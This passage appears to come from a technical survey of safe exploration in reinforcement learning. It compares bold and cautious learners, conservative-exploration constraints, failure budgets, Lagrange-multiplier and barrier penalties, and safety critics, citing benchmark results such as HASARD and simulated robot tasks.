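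Gangrade and Saligrama tested the algorithms on a problem with nine dimensions and nine unknown limits, using 100 runs of 50,000 rounds. S-COLTS and Safe-LTS, which were both given the zero action as a known safe action, did not break a limit in any run. S-COLTS had slightly lower regret than Safe-LTS and was about five times faster. The main test of the bold variants used a single draw per round and no forced exploration. The median regret was about 600, and the total violation was roughly 3,300, or 0.07 per round against a limit of 0.27. A second draw per round reduced regret considerably and increased violations slightly.

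## When to take the risk during learning

Taking risks early can lower a learner's total violations only if the learner runs long enough. The time needed depends on its early and late violation rates and on the violation rate of the cautious alternative.

### The break-even point

Suppose a bold learner breaks the limit in 20% of its first 2,000 episodes and in 0.1% of the episodes after that. A cautious learner breaks it in 1% of episodes throughout. After 2,000 episodes, the bold learner has 400 violations and the cautious one has 20. From then on, the cautious learner adds nine more violations per 1,000 episodes than the bold one, so the bold learner has the lower total only after about 42,000 more episodes, or 44,000 in all.

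If the bold phase lasts $M$ episodes, with violation rates of $p$ during it and $q$ after it, and the cautious learner's rate is $c$, the totals are equal after

$$N=M\,\frac{p-q}{c-q}\quad\text{episodes}.$$

The table keeps the bold phase as it is and varies the other two rates.

| Cautious learner's rate | Bold learner's later rate | Break-even point |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.1% | 21,000 episodes |
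| 1% | 0.1% | 44,000 |
| 1% | 0.5% | 78,000 |
| 0.5% | 0.1% | 100,000 |
| 0.2% | 0.1% | 398,000 |
| 0.1% or less | 0.1% | never |

The time to break even grows quickly as the two long-run rates approach each other. A learner with no violations has $c=0$, and no bold learner can have fewer total violations.

Bold exploration also results in fewer total violations only if the cautious learner keeps breaking the limit more often. If the cautious learner improves with experience and its violation rate falls to 0.1% after 20,000 episodes, it has 200 violations by then and the bold learner has 418. Their rates are the same afterwards, so the bold learner never catches up. If the early violations are three times as bad as the rest, the break-even point moves from 44,000 episodes to 133,000. Robots that pool their data can divide these episodes among themselves, so a fleet of a hundred reaches the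 44,000-episode break-even point after about 440 episodes each.

The violation rate of algorithms such as LSVI-AE does not drop suddenly, and the bounds on their total violations grow with the square root of the number of episodes. If a learner's total after $K$ episodes is $4\sqrt K$, it has 400 violations after 10,000 episodes and matches the cautious learner's total after 160,000. If the cautious learner's rate were half as high, the totals would match after 640,000 episodes.

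### Learning what is safe before learning the task

One schedule puts all the risk into a separate first phase. *A Two-Phase Safe Reinforcement Learning Framework for Finding the Safe Policy Space* (Westley and Rens, 2025) presents a version called Violation-Guided Identification of Safety (ViGIS), in which the agent first works out which actions are safe and then learns the task using only those.

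The designer lists $n$ hazards and sets a tolerance $p_i$ for each, the highest acceptable probability of running into it. ViGIS scores an action by how far the actual probabilities $P_i$ exceed the tolerances, averaged over all hazards:

$$\text{score}(s,a)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[P_i(s,a)-p_i\big]_+ .$$

An action counts as safe if its score is at most a threshold β. Averaging over hazards makes the test more lenient as their number grows. With four hazards, zero tolerance for each and β = 0.2, an action with an 80% chance of hitting one of them still passes.

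One variant, ViGIS-P, calculates the scores from known transition probabilities, without causing any violations. The other, ViGIS-L, is for cases where these probabilities are unknown. It learns the scores by trial and error, ignoring reward. Each trial starts in a random state and stops after a fixed number of moves, so that the trials cover the environment fairly evenly. After each move, ViGIS-L updates the action's score using the hazards in the new state and a discounted share of the lowest score among the actions available there, so the score also reflects hazards several moves later.

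ViGIS-L has to run into hazards to learn about them, so Westley and Rens intend its first phase to take place in a simulator. The agent then learns the rewards in the real environment, where they are more accurate.

Their main test was a taxi on a 10-by-10 grid with cliffs, crime, potholes and storms. Each move had an 80% chance of going the intended way and a 10% chance of slipping to each side. They compared ViGIS with a cautious form of Q-learning that values each action by a mixture of its best and worst possible outcomes. The figures are averages over 30 runs of 20,000 trials, with β set to zero.

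| Method | Violations per trial |
|---|---|
| ViGIS-L | 0.20 |
| ViGIS-P | 0.71 |
| Cautious Q-learning | 1.51 |

Ordinary Q-learning earned far more reward than any of the three. All of ViGIS-P's violations happened on two squares where every available move risked a hazard. ViGIS-P checks only one move ahead, so it doesn't avoid such squares. Making the taxi stop there removed the violations, but someone then has to fetch it. In a simpler game in which a robber avoids a guard, both variants had no violations. In a pole-balancing task with a neural network, ViGIS-L had 5.65 violations per trial, compared with 7.92 for the same network without it.

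These counts appear to cover only the second phase. In the taxi test, ViGIS-L had 1.31 fewer violations per trial than cautious Q-learning, or about 26,000 fewer over the whole run. If the first phase takes place in a simulator, its violations do no harm. Otherwise, ViGIS-L would reduce total violations only if that phase caused fewer than about 26,000.

### A first phase of limited length

In *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Shu and colleagues (2026) prove a bound on how long the risky phase can last. Their agent pursues several goals at once, such as speed and low energy use, and starts without a safe policy. They assume only that some policy satisfies the constraints with room to spare.

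In the first phase, the agent ignores its goals and searches for a policy that is well within every limit. It uses two opposing learning rules. One shifts weight towards the limits that the agent has met by the smallest margin so far, and the other chooses policies that reduce the weighted cost. For each limit, the agent keeps a running total of how far the observed costs have fallen below it, counting any excess as negative. The phase ends when every total passes a threshold that grows with the square root of the number of episodes. If the search is competent, the totals grow in proportion to the number of episodes, so they eventually pass the threshold. The agent then has a safe baseline, which is to pick one of the first phase's policies at random.

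If the phase lasts $t_s$ episodes, the hard violation over the whole run is at most

$$d\,t_s,\qquad\text{with } t_s \text{ at most of order } \frac{H^4S^2A+nd^2}{\zeta^2},$$

with high probability. Here $n$ is the number of limits, ζ is the Slater constant, and $d$ is 1 for limits on a single step and $H$ for limits on a whole episode. Every policy after the first phase is safe, because the agent mixes each ambitious policy with enough of the baseline to stay within the limit.

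For the five-by-five grid, with a Slater constant of 0.5, the formula gives 100 million episodes even without constants and logarithms. Prior knowledge makes a great difference. If the robot knows that the detour is safe but doesn't know its cost, it can measure the cost by driving the detour. In a run of a million episodes, this takes at most about 58,000 episodes at 95% confidence and causes no violations.

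The bound of $d\,t_s$ is loose because it assumes the largest possible excess in every episode of the first phase. Under the stopping rule, the observed costs are below the limit on average by the end of the phase, so the soft total is already negative.

The lower bound of order $\sqrt K$ for learners that start without a safe policy doesn't apply here, because some policy has slack that the agent can use. Even the limits on single steps apply to the average cost at that step, so the agent can offset high costs in some states with low costs in others. As the slack shrinks towards zero, the bound on the first phase grows without limit.

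### Saving up for later risks

The opposite schedule begins with safe behaviour and takes its risks later. It suits problems in which the harm is lost income, such as a company that wants to try new strategies without falling far behind its current one. Researchers call this conservative exploration as well, but "conservative" refers here to a minimum reward and not to a pessimistic estimate of cost. Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, give the usual constraint for bandits, which dates from 2016:

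$$\sum_{i=1}^{t} r(a_i)\;\ge\;(1-\alpha)\,t\,r(a_b)\quad\text{for every } t.$$

Here $r(a_i)$ is the expected reward of the action in round $i$, $a_b$ is the baseline action, and α is the fraction of the baseline's reward that the agent may give up.

Suppose the company's current strategy earns 100 a day and α is 0.1. Each day on that strategy earns 10 more than the constraint requires, and the company can save this surplus to spend on experiments. A one-day experiment that might earn nothing uses up 90. After 90 ordinary days, the company has saved 900, enough for ten such experiments.

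*A Reduction-Based Framework for Conservative Bandits and Reinforcement Learning* (2021) shows that the budget needed for *budget first* doesn't depend on how long the exploration will last. Suppose the best strategy would earn 120 a day, and an exploring company falls behind it by at most $300\sqrt t$ in total after $t$ days. The constraint requires only 90 a day, so the company's deficit against the constraint is at most $300\sqrt t-30t$. This bound peaks at 750 after 25 days, then shrinks because the 30-a-day margin between the best strategy and the constraint grows faster than the company's shortfall. Once the company has saved 750, which takes 75 ordinary days, it can explore freely for any length of time without violating the constraint.

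In general, if exploration loses at most $C\sqrt t$ compared with the best policy, the number of baseline rounds is

$$\frac{C^2}{4\kappa(\kappa+\Delta_0)},$$

where κ is the permitted loss per round (10 in the example) and $\Delta_0$ is the gap between the baseline and the best policy (20). The paper also proves that no algorithm can improve on the resulting regret by more than a constant factor. Calculating the budget in advance requires knowing $\Delta_0$. An agent that doesn't know it can instead work out the lowest plausible reward of each policy it wants to try, and return to the baseline whenever the budget would not cover that.

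Extending this to reinforcement learning is harder because actions have lasting effects. In a bandit, every use of the baseline adds to the budget. In a task with states, an experiment can leave the agent somewhere from which even the baseline does badly. Episodes largely solve this problem, since the agent goes back to the start each time. The constraint of Garcelon and colleagues for episodic tasks is

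$$\sum_{j=1}^{k} V_r^{\pi_j}\;\ge\;(1-\alpha)\,k\,V_r^{\pi_b}\quad\text{for every } k,$$

where $\pi_b$ is the baseline policy. For tasks that never restart, they assume that every policy eventually reaches every state, so the agent can always recover.

They tested CUCRL2, their algorithm for tasks without restarts, on a stock-keeping problem with room for six items. The baseline earned 0.565 per step and the best policy 0.603. Over 70,000 steps and 100 runs, CUCRL2 always met the constraint. It followed the baseline at first, then mixed in exploratory policies, and finally behaved like UCRL2, the unconstrained algorithm it is based on. The first stage was shorter when α was larger. UCRL2 learned faster but often broke the constraint in the first 15,000 steps, especially when α was small.

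### When every episode has to meet the limit

The saved budget acts as a soft limit on the total across episodes, because episodes that stay under the limit offset those that exceed it. It therefore doesn't help when every episode must meet the limit on its own.

In *Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2023) require every episode to have an expected reward of at least γ. Running the baseline first provides information, which is why DOPE does so, but even 10,000 baseline episodes would not allow the learner to run a later episode with an expected reward below γ.

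Only the slack within each episode remains. StepMix considers policies that follow the baseline for some number of steps and then switch to the most promising policy found so far. It finds the earliest switch at which the policy's lowest plausible reward is still at least γ, then mixes this policy with the one that switches a step earlier. For example, if γ is 2.2, and the lowest plausible reward is 2.5 when switching after step 3 and 1.9 when switching after step 2, a half-and-half mixture gives exactly 2.2. The two policies differ only at step 3, so the agent tosses a fair coin at that step to choose between them.

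This stricter rule costs surprisingly little. Ignoring logarithms and some lower-order terms, the regret bounds are

$$\sqrt{H^3SAK}+\frac{H^3SA\,\Delta_0}{\kappa(\kappa+\Delta_0)}\;\;\text{(saved budget)}\qquad\text{and}\qquad \sqrt{H^3SAK}+\frac{H^3SA\,\Delta_0}{\kappa^2}\;\;\text{(StepMix)}.$$

Only the fixed term differs, and it is three times as large for StepMix if the baseline is 0.2 below the best policy and the permitted loss is 0.1. The growing term is the same as with no constraint, whereas for DOPE it is divided by the slack. StepMix has an easier problem in this respect, because its constraint is a minimum on the same reward that it maximises. The best policy earns at least as much as the baseline, so it is comfortably above the threshold. In a general CMDP, the best policy may lie exactly on the limit, where pessimistic cost estimates keep ruling it out.

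In random test problems with five states, StepMix had no violations, while an unconstrained algorithm had some in the early episodes. Raising γ delayed convergence. On four-state problems, DOPE left the baseline earlier than StepMix but had much higher regret, and OptPess-LP never left it.

*Uniformly Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Ma and colleagues, 2023) goes further and forbids offsetting even within an episode. Each episode has a budget η. Every action worse than the current baseline's choice uses some of it, and later good actions don't replenish it. The baseline improves as data accumulate, so a doctor who has discovered a good treatment isn't allowed to go back to experimenting with much worse ones.

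Xu and colleagues spread one exploratory episode over several real ones so that the agent can explore situations that arise only late in an episode. It would never explore these if it began exploring at the start of every episode and stopped when the budget ran out. In their method, when the budget runs out, the agent records its current state and follows the baseline for the rest of the episode. In later episodes, it follows the baseline until it reaches that state again, then resumes exploring. The method depends on two strong assumptions: every policy can reach every state fairly quickly, and no single action uses more than half the budget.

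In simulated HIV treatment, the best return with this method was between 3.72 and 3.84 million, depending on the budget. Ordinary Q-learning reached 3.82 million but broke the constraint far more often. In simulated sepsis treatment, the method met the constraint most of the time. It spreads the risk thinly across patients instead of concentrating it on the first or the last.

### A fixed number of failures

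A designer can also cap the number of failures and let the agent decide when to risk them. This makes sense if each failure is harmful but tolerable, such as a fall that requires an hour of repairs.

Suppose a walking robot has 100 speed settings and always falls above some unknown setting. With no falls allowed, it can't go beyond speeds already known to be safe. With one fall allowed, it has to try the settings in order, which may take 100 tests. With two, it can start with setting 14, then try 27, then 39, continuing in shrinking jumps. After the first fall, it returns to the last safe setting and goes up one setting at a time. This takes at most 14 tests. Allowing three falls reduces the maximum to nine tests, and allowing five reduces it to seven. Allowing more doesn't help, because seven tests are the fewest that can distinguish all the possibilities.

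Most of the time saved therefore comes from the first few permitted failures. With two falls allowed, the best plan is also bold at first and cautious afterwards, but for a different reason than in the break-even calculation. Here the robot is trying to finish quickly within its allowance, rather than to fall as rarely as possible. With one fall allowed, it never falls more than once, however slowly it learns.

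Excursion search applies a failure budget to Bayesian optimisation, a family of methods for tuning a system's settings that includes SafeOpt. It accepts more risk while many failures are left and less as they run out. A simple rule of this kind would set the accepted risk per trial to the number of failures left divided by the number of trials left. With a budget of ten failures over 100 trials, the agent could start by accepting a 10% risk. If it had failed nine times in the first 20 trials, it would have to reduce the risk to 1.25%, because one failure would be left for 80 trials.

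A discovery is worth more when the agent has many trials left to use it. An improvement of one point per trial adds 90 points if the agent finds it after ten of 100 trials, and only ten points if it finds it after 90. However, the agent has the least information at the start, so it may choose its early risks badly. Failure budgets work best when a single failure is informative. When safety outcomes are noisy, ruling out a slightly unsafe action can take a thousand trials, so an allowance of ten failures would be of little use.

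### What permission to exceed the limit slightly saves

A designer can allow a small excess over the limit instead of allowing some failures. Under the bounds of Liu, Li and Yang, learning a final policy that may exceed the limit by up to ε takes far fewer episodes than learning one that may not exceed it at all. For the grid, with ε = 0.1 and a Slater constant ζ of 0.5, the bounds give 10 million and 4 billion episodes respectively, ignoring constants and logarithms. In both cases, the final policy may earn up to ε less than the best one.

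The difference comes from the precision with which the agent has to know its costs. When a small excess is acceptable, the algorithm plans with a limit that is looser by ε/2, and errors of about that size do no harm. In the grid, that is 0.05. When no excess is acceptable, it plans with a tighter limit, but tightening the limit by some amount $x$ can lower the best achievable reward by as much as $Hx/\zeta$. To keep this loss to ε/2, the algorithm can tighten the limit by only

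$$x=\frac{\zeta\varepsilon}{2H},$$

which is 0.0025 in the grid. The costs therefore have to be 20 times as precise, and that takes 400 times as many episodes.

Liu, Li and Yang bound only the soft total during training, so single episodes may exceed the limit by a wide margin in either case. The returned policy is a random choice among all the policies used in training, so its expected cost is the average of theirs. It is strictly safe only if the soft total over all of training is zero or less. Even then, the guarantee holds only on average over the draw, so someone who runs the returned policy may still draw one of the unsafe early policies.

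The 400-fold saving therefore comes entirely from accepting a slightly unsafe result, not from taking risks during training, which both versions allow.

### Bold first, conservative afterwards

A natural compromise is to explore boldly until the agent has learned enough to find a safe policy, then switch to conservative exploration. The method of Li, Shu and colleagues roughly follows this pattern, although its first phase searches for safety rather than reward. Their theorem supports part of the case for this compromise. Total violations stop growing after the switch, so any method that keeps breaking the limit at a constant rate must eventually have more.

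The theorem doesn't establish when that happens. For the grid, $d\,t_s$ is a billion units of excess, so a competing method that exceeded the limit by 0.01 per episode would need 100 billion episodes to accumulate as much. The true break-even point is probably much earlier, because the bound is so crude, but finding it would take an experiment. The ViGIS results can't show where it is either if they leave out the violations of the first phase.

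A convincing test would start a two-phase learner and a cautious learner with the same knowledge, let the cautious learner improve too, count every violation from the first episode, and run until the two totals cross. Comparing the two-phase learner only with ordinary Q-learning, or counting its violations only after it switches phases, would make bold early exploration look better than it is.

The agent must also decide when to switch. Suppose, as before, that the bold learner breaks the limit in 20% of episodes during its bold phase, but that its later rate depends on how long this phase lasts. For illustration, let the later rate be $2/M$ after a bold phase of $M$ episodes, which gives the earlier figure of 0.1% for $M$ = 2,000. Over $N$ episodes, the total is then

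$$0.2M+\frac{2}{M}(N-M),\quad\text{which is lowest when } M=\sqrt{10N}.$$

A learner that will run for 16,000 episodes should explore boldly for only 400 of them. Its total violations then roughly match the cautious learner's 160, so switching at the right time lowers the break-even point from 44,000 episodes to about 16,000.

This works only if the length of the run is known in advance. A learner meant to run for a million episodes should explore boldly for about 3,200 of them. If its owner stops it after 10,000, it will have about 640 violations, compared with 100 for the cautious learner.

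## Penalties and safety critics in deep reinforcement learning

To decide when to stop exploring boldly, an agent needs an estimate of its remaining uncertainty. The algorithms in the theory get this estimate by counting visits, but counting doesn't work for a robot with a camera, which almost never receives exactly the same image twice. Deep reinforcement learning instead trains neural networks to estimate rewards and costs from similar past situations. Each network outputs a single number without a confidence interval, and nobody can calculate how wrong that number might be in an unfamiliar situation.

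A partial substitute is an ensemble of networks trained from different random starting points. If their estimates disagree, the agent is probably in an unfamiliar situation. Agreement is weaker evidence that the situation is familiar, because networks trained on the same data can all make the same mistake.

How boldly most deep agents explore depends on the weight they put on cost, the size of the penalty for failure, the errors in their cost estimates and the randomness in their actions. These agents never choose between the highest and the lowest plausible cost.

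Deep agents usually explore by adding random noise to their actions, regardless of danger. Suppose a robot drives along a ledge for 50 steps, and noise pushes it sideways at each step. If the edge is two standard deviations away, the robot has a 68% chance of going over it at least once. Halving the noise reduces this to about 0.2%, but the robot also explores less everywhere else. Some algorithms start with a period of purely random actions. In *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024) began three of their five algorithms with 5,000 random steps. Episodes in their simplest task last at most 50 steps, so the agents there acted at random for at least 100 episodes before any safety mechanism could influence them.

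### How a multiplier lets violations happen first

The most common way to put a weight on cost is the Lagrange multiplier λ. After each batch of episodes, the agent compares the measured cost $\hat C$ with the limit $d$ and updates

$$\lambda\;\leftarrow\;\big[\lambda+\eta\,(\hat C-d)\big]_+ ,$$

where η is the learning rate. The agent has to exceed the limit before λ can rise, and simple arithmetic shows by how much. Suppose the agent behaves safely only once λ reaches some value λ*. Until then every update adds η times the excess, so the total violation by that point is

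$$\frac{\lambda^*-\lambda_0}{\eta},$$

where $\lambda_0$ is the starting value. The grid robot switches to the detour when λ reaches 2. If it starts at zero with η = 0.1, it will collect 20 units of excess first, which takes 40 trips through the water. Starting at 1 halves this total, and a learning rate of 0.01 multiplies it by ten.

Published experiments usually start λ at or near zero. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (Gao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) starts it at 0.001 with a learning rate of 0.035. One of the algorithms that Eckel and colleagues tested starts it at zero with a rate of 0.0003. With the simple update above, raising λ by 1 takes about 29 units of excess at the first rate and about 3,300 at the second. In both cases, cost has almost no effect on the agent's behavior at first, so the agent explores boldly by default.

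The policy also responds late because a neural network changes gradually, so the agent may keep breaking the limit for some time after λ passes the critical value. Suppose the grid robot takes 20 more episodes to change its route, by which time λ has risen to 3. The robot then takes the detour and λ falls, but it continues with the detour for 20 episodes after λ drops below 2, so λ reaches 1 before the robot returns to the water. From then on, 40 wet trips alternate with 40 dry ones. The delay doesn't change the long-run rate of violation, but it groups the violations into long streaks.

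Similar swings appear in HASARD (Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy, 2025), a benchmark built on the video game Doom. The agent sees only what a player would see on screen. In the task Remedy Rush, it must collect health items and avoid harmful ones. Tomilin and colleagues mapped where an agent went during 100 million steps of training. It first moved at random, then collected items recklessly, with a high safety cost. To bring that cost below the limit, it hardly moved at all for a while, and only later found a policy that was both safe and rewarding.

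That agent already used an improved multiplier, PPOPID, which combines a 2020 method with PPO, a standard deep learning algorithm. It sets

$$\lambda=\big[K_P\cdot\text{current excess}+K_I\cdot\text{accumulated excess}+K_D\cdot\text{recent rise in cost}\big]_+ .$$

The accumulated excess serves as the ordinary multiplier. The current excess makes λ jump as soon as the agent exceeds the limit and drop when it returns. The last term can raise λ while the cost is still below the limit but climbing. In Collateral Damage, where the agent fires rockets at moving targets among bystanders, PPOPID earned 43.3 points at a cost of 5.0, while PPOLag, the version with an ordinary multiplier, earned 29.1 at a cost of 5.6. These averages over five runs at the end of 500 million steps show that better control of λ can produce a better final policy, but they don't measure how many bystanders the agents hit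 during training.

### Raising the price before the limit

A more direct answer to the delay is to charge the agent before it breaks the limit. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization with Preemptive Penalty*, add a barrier to the objective. Let $g$ be the predicted cost of the new policy minus the limit, so that $g$ is negative while the policy is safe. The penalty is

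$$\varphi(g)=\begin{cases}-\dfrac1\tau\ln(-g) & \text{if } g\le-\dfrac1{\tau^2},\\[2mm] \tau g-\dfrac1\tau\ln\dfrac1{\tau^2}+\dfrac1\tau & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where τ is a positive number that the designer chooses. Its slope acts as the price of one more unit of cost. With τ = 10, the price is 0.1 when the agent is one unit below the limit, 1 when it is 0.1 below, and 10 when it is 0.01 below. From there on it stays at 10. The price depends only on where the policy is now, so the agent doesn't have to accumulate violations to raise it.

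Unlike the barrier in ZO-LBPG, this one has a linear section that gives a finite gradient back toward the limit when the agent has already exceeded it, so the agent can start with an unsafe policy.

The method, called PCPO, also gives the agent a bonus for exploring near the limit. The bonus is largest for actions that strongly affect the cost. It depends on the absolute size of that effect, so an action that raises the cost gets the same bonus as one that lowers it by the same amount. The agent therefore relies on the barrier to stay within the limit.

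Yang and colleagues trained four simulated robots to walk or run under a speed limit, with six runs each. They set the cost limit at half the cost an unconstrained agent incurred. The table compares PCPO with TRPOLag, which uses an ordinary multiplier. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals for the average cost per episode.

| Robot | Limit | TRPOLag cost | PCPO cost | TRPOLag reward | PCPO reward |
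|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 250 | 259 ± 40 | 239 ± 3 | 1,307 | 1,342 |
| Walker | 333 | 295 ± 61 | 313 ± 18 | 2,785 | 3,572 |
| Ant | 465 | 467 ± 110 | 449 ± 8 | 3,444 | 3,752 |
| HalfCheetah | 450 | 515 ± 294 | 432 ± 16 | 3,303 | 3,747 |

PCPO kept its average cost below the limit for every robot, and its costs varied far less between runs. Yang and colleagues credit the preemptive penalty, but TRPOLag lacks both that penalty and the exploration bonus, so this comparison can't separate their effects. An older barrier method, IPO, exceeded the limit for three of the four robots, which suggests that a barrier alone is not enough.

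They also state that PCPO's total violation is lower than that of multiplier methods, by a gap that grows without bound. This can't be true of every problem if the total includes only costs above the limit, because both totals are zero when the limit is so loose that no policy exceeds it. The measured costs are better evidence, though they are averages per episode rather than totals over training.

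### Fixed penalties for failure

The designer can also choose a fixed penalty instead of a multiplier. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (Thomas, Luo and Ma, 2022) presents an algorithm called *Safe Model-Based Policy Optimization* (SMBPO) and gives a formula for how large the penalty has to be. SMBPO treats a failure as a state the agent can never leave, where it receives a reward of −C at every step. Some states are not failures yet but make one inevitable. For example, a car may be too close to a pedestrian to brake in time. Thomas and colleagues assume that the failure then follows within $H^*$ steps.

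An agent that takes a doomed action earns at most $r_{\max}$ per step until the failure and −C afterwards. An agent that stays safe earns at least $r_{\min}$ per step forever. If later rewards count for less by a factor γ per step, the safe choice is better whenever

$$C\;>\;\frac{r_{\max}-r_{\min}}{\gamma^{H^*}}-r_{\max}.$$

With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, the penalty C has to exceed about 0.11 if failure follows within 10 steps, and about 1.73 if it can take 100 steps. The penalty has to grow with the delay because the agent discounts distant failures.

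The agent learns an ensemble of models that predict the effects of its actions, and uses them to simulate the next ten steps. It can therefore learn to avoid some failures without experiencing them. The theory requires the agent to plan for the worst next state its models predict. In practice, Thomas and colleagues used the average prediction because the worst case seemed too conservative and hindered exploration.

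In theory, any penalty C above the threshold makes the best policy perfectly safe, so a larger one should make no difference. But an agent that averages over uncertain predictions weighs the chance of failure against the reward, so C determines how much predicted risk it accepts. A failure lowers the total return by about $C/(1-\gamma)$, or 100 C here. To gain 10 points, the agent would therefore accept a predicted risk of up to 10% if C is 1, but only 1% if C is 10.

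Thomas and colleagues tested this by fixing C at different values. With a larger C, SMBPO had substantially fewer violations but learned to earn reward more slowly. They report this result only as curves. In their main comparison on four simulated robots, with five runs each, SMBPO matched or beat the rewards of several model-free algorithms and had a fraction of their violations. Those algorithms are now several years old, so the comparison is weak evidence about current methods, but later experiments with penalties found the same tradeoff.

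In HASARD, Tomilin and colleagues tested four cost weights in a version of PPO that subtracts the weighted cost from the reward. In Remedy Rush, the agent picked up about 50 harmful items per episode with a weight of 0.1, 23 with a weight of 0.5 and 6 with a weight of 1. With a weight of 2 it picked up almost none, but its reward fell from 18 to zero. The agents with multipliers picked up about five harmful items on the same task while earning more than 36 points, so a useful policy existed that none of the four weights produced.

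### When the limit is zero

HASARD also has a version with hard constraints, in which the limit is zero and a violation either ends the episode or causes a severe setback. For example, an agent that overloads itself in Armament Burden loses all the weapons it has collected. The table shows the average reward at the end of training on the easiest level, over five runs.

| Task | PPO, ignoring cost | Fixed penalty | Multiplier (PPOLag) |
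|---|---|---|---|
| Armament Burden | 13.97 | 5.19 | 0.01 |
| Volcanic Venture | 15.47 | 0.65 | 1.15 |
| Remedy Rush | 18.09 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Collateral Damage | 10.12 | 0.47 | 0.15 |
| Precipice Plunge | 38.40 | 37.00 | 194.4 |
| Detonator's Dilemma | 3.73 | 0.67 | 0.03 |

The agent with a fixed penalty earned almost no reward in four of the six tasks, and PPOLag earned almost none in five. Tomilin and colleagues attribute this to penalties so severe that the agents stopped exploring. PPOLag was still not completely safe, since its average cost was above zero in five tasks.

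The exception is Precipice Plunge, where the agent has to get to the bottom of a cave. The other two agents jumped, collected the reward for the first drop and ended the episode. PPOLag learned to climb down without falling.

The update rule for λ partly explains the failures. With a limit of zero, the measured cost can never be below the limit, so λ can rise but never fall. One unlucky phase early in training therefore makes the agent permanently more cautious. LSVI-AE's penalty weight also never falls, but its confidence bounds exempt actions that might still be safe, and PPOLag has no such bounds.

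Tomilin and colleagues suggest lowering the limit to zero gradually, but they did not test this. Instead, they tested whether practice on easier levels helps under the ordinary limit. One PPOPID agent trained for 300 million steps on the hardest level of Remedy Rush and scored 6.7 points. Another divided the same number of steps equally among the three levels and scored 18.8 on the hardest, with a cost still just under 5. Part of the excessive caution therefore came from starting with a task that was too hard.

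### How cost estimates come to be too low

An agent can also be bold because its safety critic, the network that estimates the future cost of each action, is wrong. Gao and colleagues argue that the critic tends to underestimate this cost, and that the underestimation is a major cause of violations during training.

Suppose ten actions all have a true cost of 0.5, and the critic's estimates have random errors with mean zero and a standard deviation of 0.1. An agent that minimises estimated cost picks the action with the lowest estimate, which is about 0.35 on average, so the critic underestimates the chosen action's cost by about 0.15. Deep agents often adjust their policy gradually instead of picking the minimum, but each adjustment favours actions with low estimates, which also leads to underestimated costs.

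The error then spreads because the critic learns partly from its own estimates of future costs. If each step adds an underestimate of 0.05 and future costs are discounted by 1% per step, the total underestimate can reach 5. A policy with a true cost of 30 can then appear to meet a limit of 25.

Gao and colleagues checked the critics in two existing algorithms, one of which uses the improved multiplier described above. At various points in training, they compared each critic's cost estimates with the average cost of 1,000 episodes under the current policy. The estimates were consistently and significantly too low across several tasks.

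An agent whose safety critic underestimates cost resembles one that follows the bold rule, since both act on a cost below the best estimate. But the critic's error adds unintended risk. It arises because the agent selects actions with low predicted cost, and unlike the bold rule's margin, it has no known size and doesn't reliably shrink.

The multiplier can correct some of this, since it usually responds to measured costs. But the agent must incur those costs before they can be measured, so the correction is again delayed. PCPO's preemptive penalty has a similar weakness. It relies on the critic to predict how a policy change will affect the cost, so it may also come too late if the critic underestimates that effect.

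### Critics that overestimate danger

An early remedy was to train the critic to overestimate risk instead. In *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020) use a critic that estimates the probability of a catastrophic failure, such as a walking robot falling over. While fitting the critic to past data, they also push its estimates up for actions the current policy would choose and down for actions in that data. The two adjustments roughly cancel for familiar actions, but actions that the policy now favours and has rarely tried end up with estimates that are too high.

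The agent uses the critic as a filter. It draws an action from its policy, rejects it if the estimated risk is above a threshold, and draws again. In the practical version, it draws 100 actions and takes the acceptable one with the lowest estimated risk, or the lowest overall if none is acceptable. Either way, it takes the action with the lowest estimate of the 100, so the threshold doesn't affect which action it takes. The limit on failures still matters because it enters the policy update through a multiplier.

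Taking the lowest of 100 estimates also brings back the problem that Gao and colleagues describe. If all the actions are equally risky, the lowest estimate will be about 2.5 standard deviations too low on average. The deliberate overestimation has to be large enough to offset this error.

Bharadhwaj and colleagues tested the method on five simulated tasks, including steering around traps, pushing a block without toppling it and walking on four legs. Its rate of catastrophic failures was up to 50% lower than that of earlier safe exploration methods, and its rewards were similar or better. A stricter limit led to fewer failures and slower learning, as a larger C did for SMBPO.

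Even with the limit set to zero, the agents failed quite often at first, and the failure rate dropped after about 500 episodes. A critic needs examples of failure before it can recognise danger, and its early estimates are poor whether it tends to overestimate or underestimate risk. This pattern is consistent with the theory that if the permitted probability of failure shrinks at the right rate, the total number of failures grows at most with the square root of the number of steps, as it does for bold algorithms. A conservative critic therefore cannot replace a known safe policy.

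### Remembering where the danger was

MICE, the 2025 method of Gao and colleagues, raises cost estimates only near places where the agent has already been in trouble. It keeps a memory of recent states that had a positive cost. For each new state $s$, it finds the ten most similar states in the memory and adds an extra cost of

$$c^I(s)=\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{10}\frac{\xi}{\ell_i^2+\xi}},\qquad \xi=0.001,$$

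where $\ell_i$ is the distance to the $i$-th of them. Before rescaling, the extra cost is 3.2 for a state identical to all ten, 0.95 at a distance of 0.1 from each, and only 0.1 at a distance of 1.

The critic learns from the real cost plus β times this extra cost. MICE raises β when the critic's estimates are below the costs the agent observes, and lowers it when they are above. The formula also multiplies β by $\gamma^n$ after $n$ updates. With γ = 0.99, that factor alone is below 1% after 500 updates. The proof that the estimates converge to the true costs requires the extra cost to vanish, but the formula then offers little protection if the agent finds a new danger late in training.

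The conservative critic overestimates the risk of unfamiliar actions, while MICE adds almost nothing to the cost of a state unlike any in its memory. A MICE agent is therefore bold in new places and careful in places that have already proved dangerous. Unlike COX-Q and SOOPER, it doesn't look for informative actions within the limit. It also can't prevent the first violation in a new place. Gao and colleagues suggest filling the memory from existing records for tasks such as driving, where collecting unsafe experiences is too expensive.

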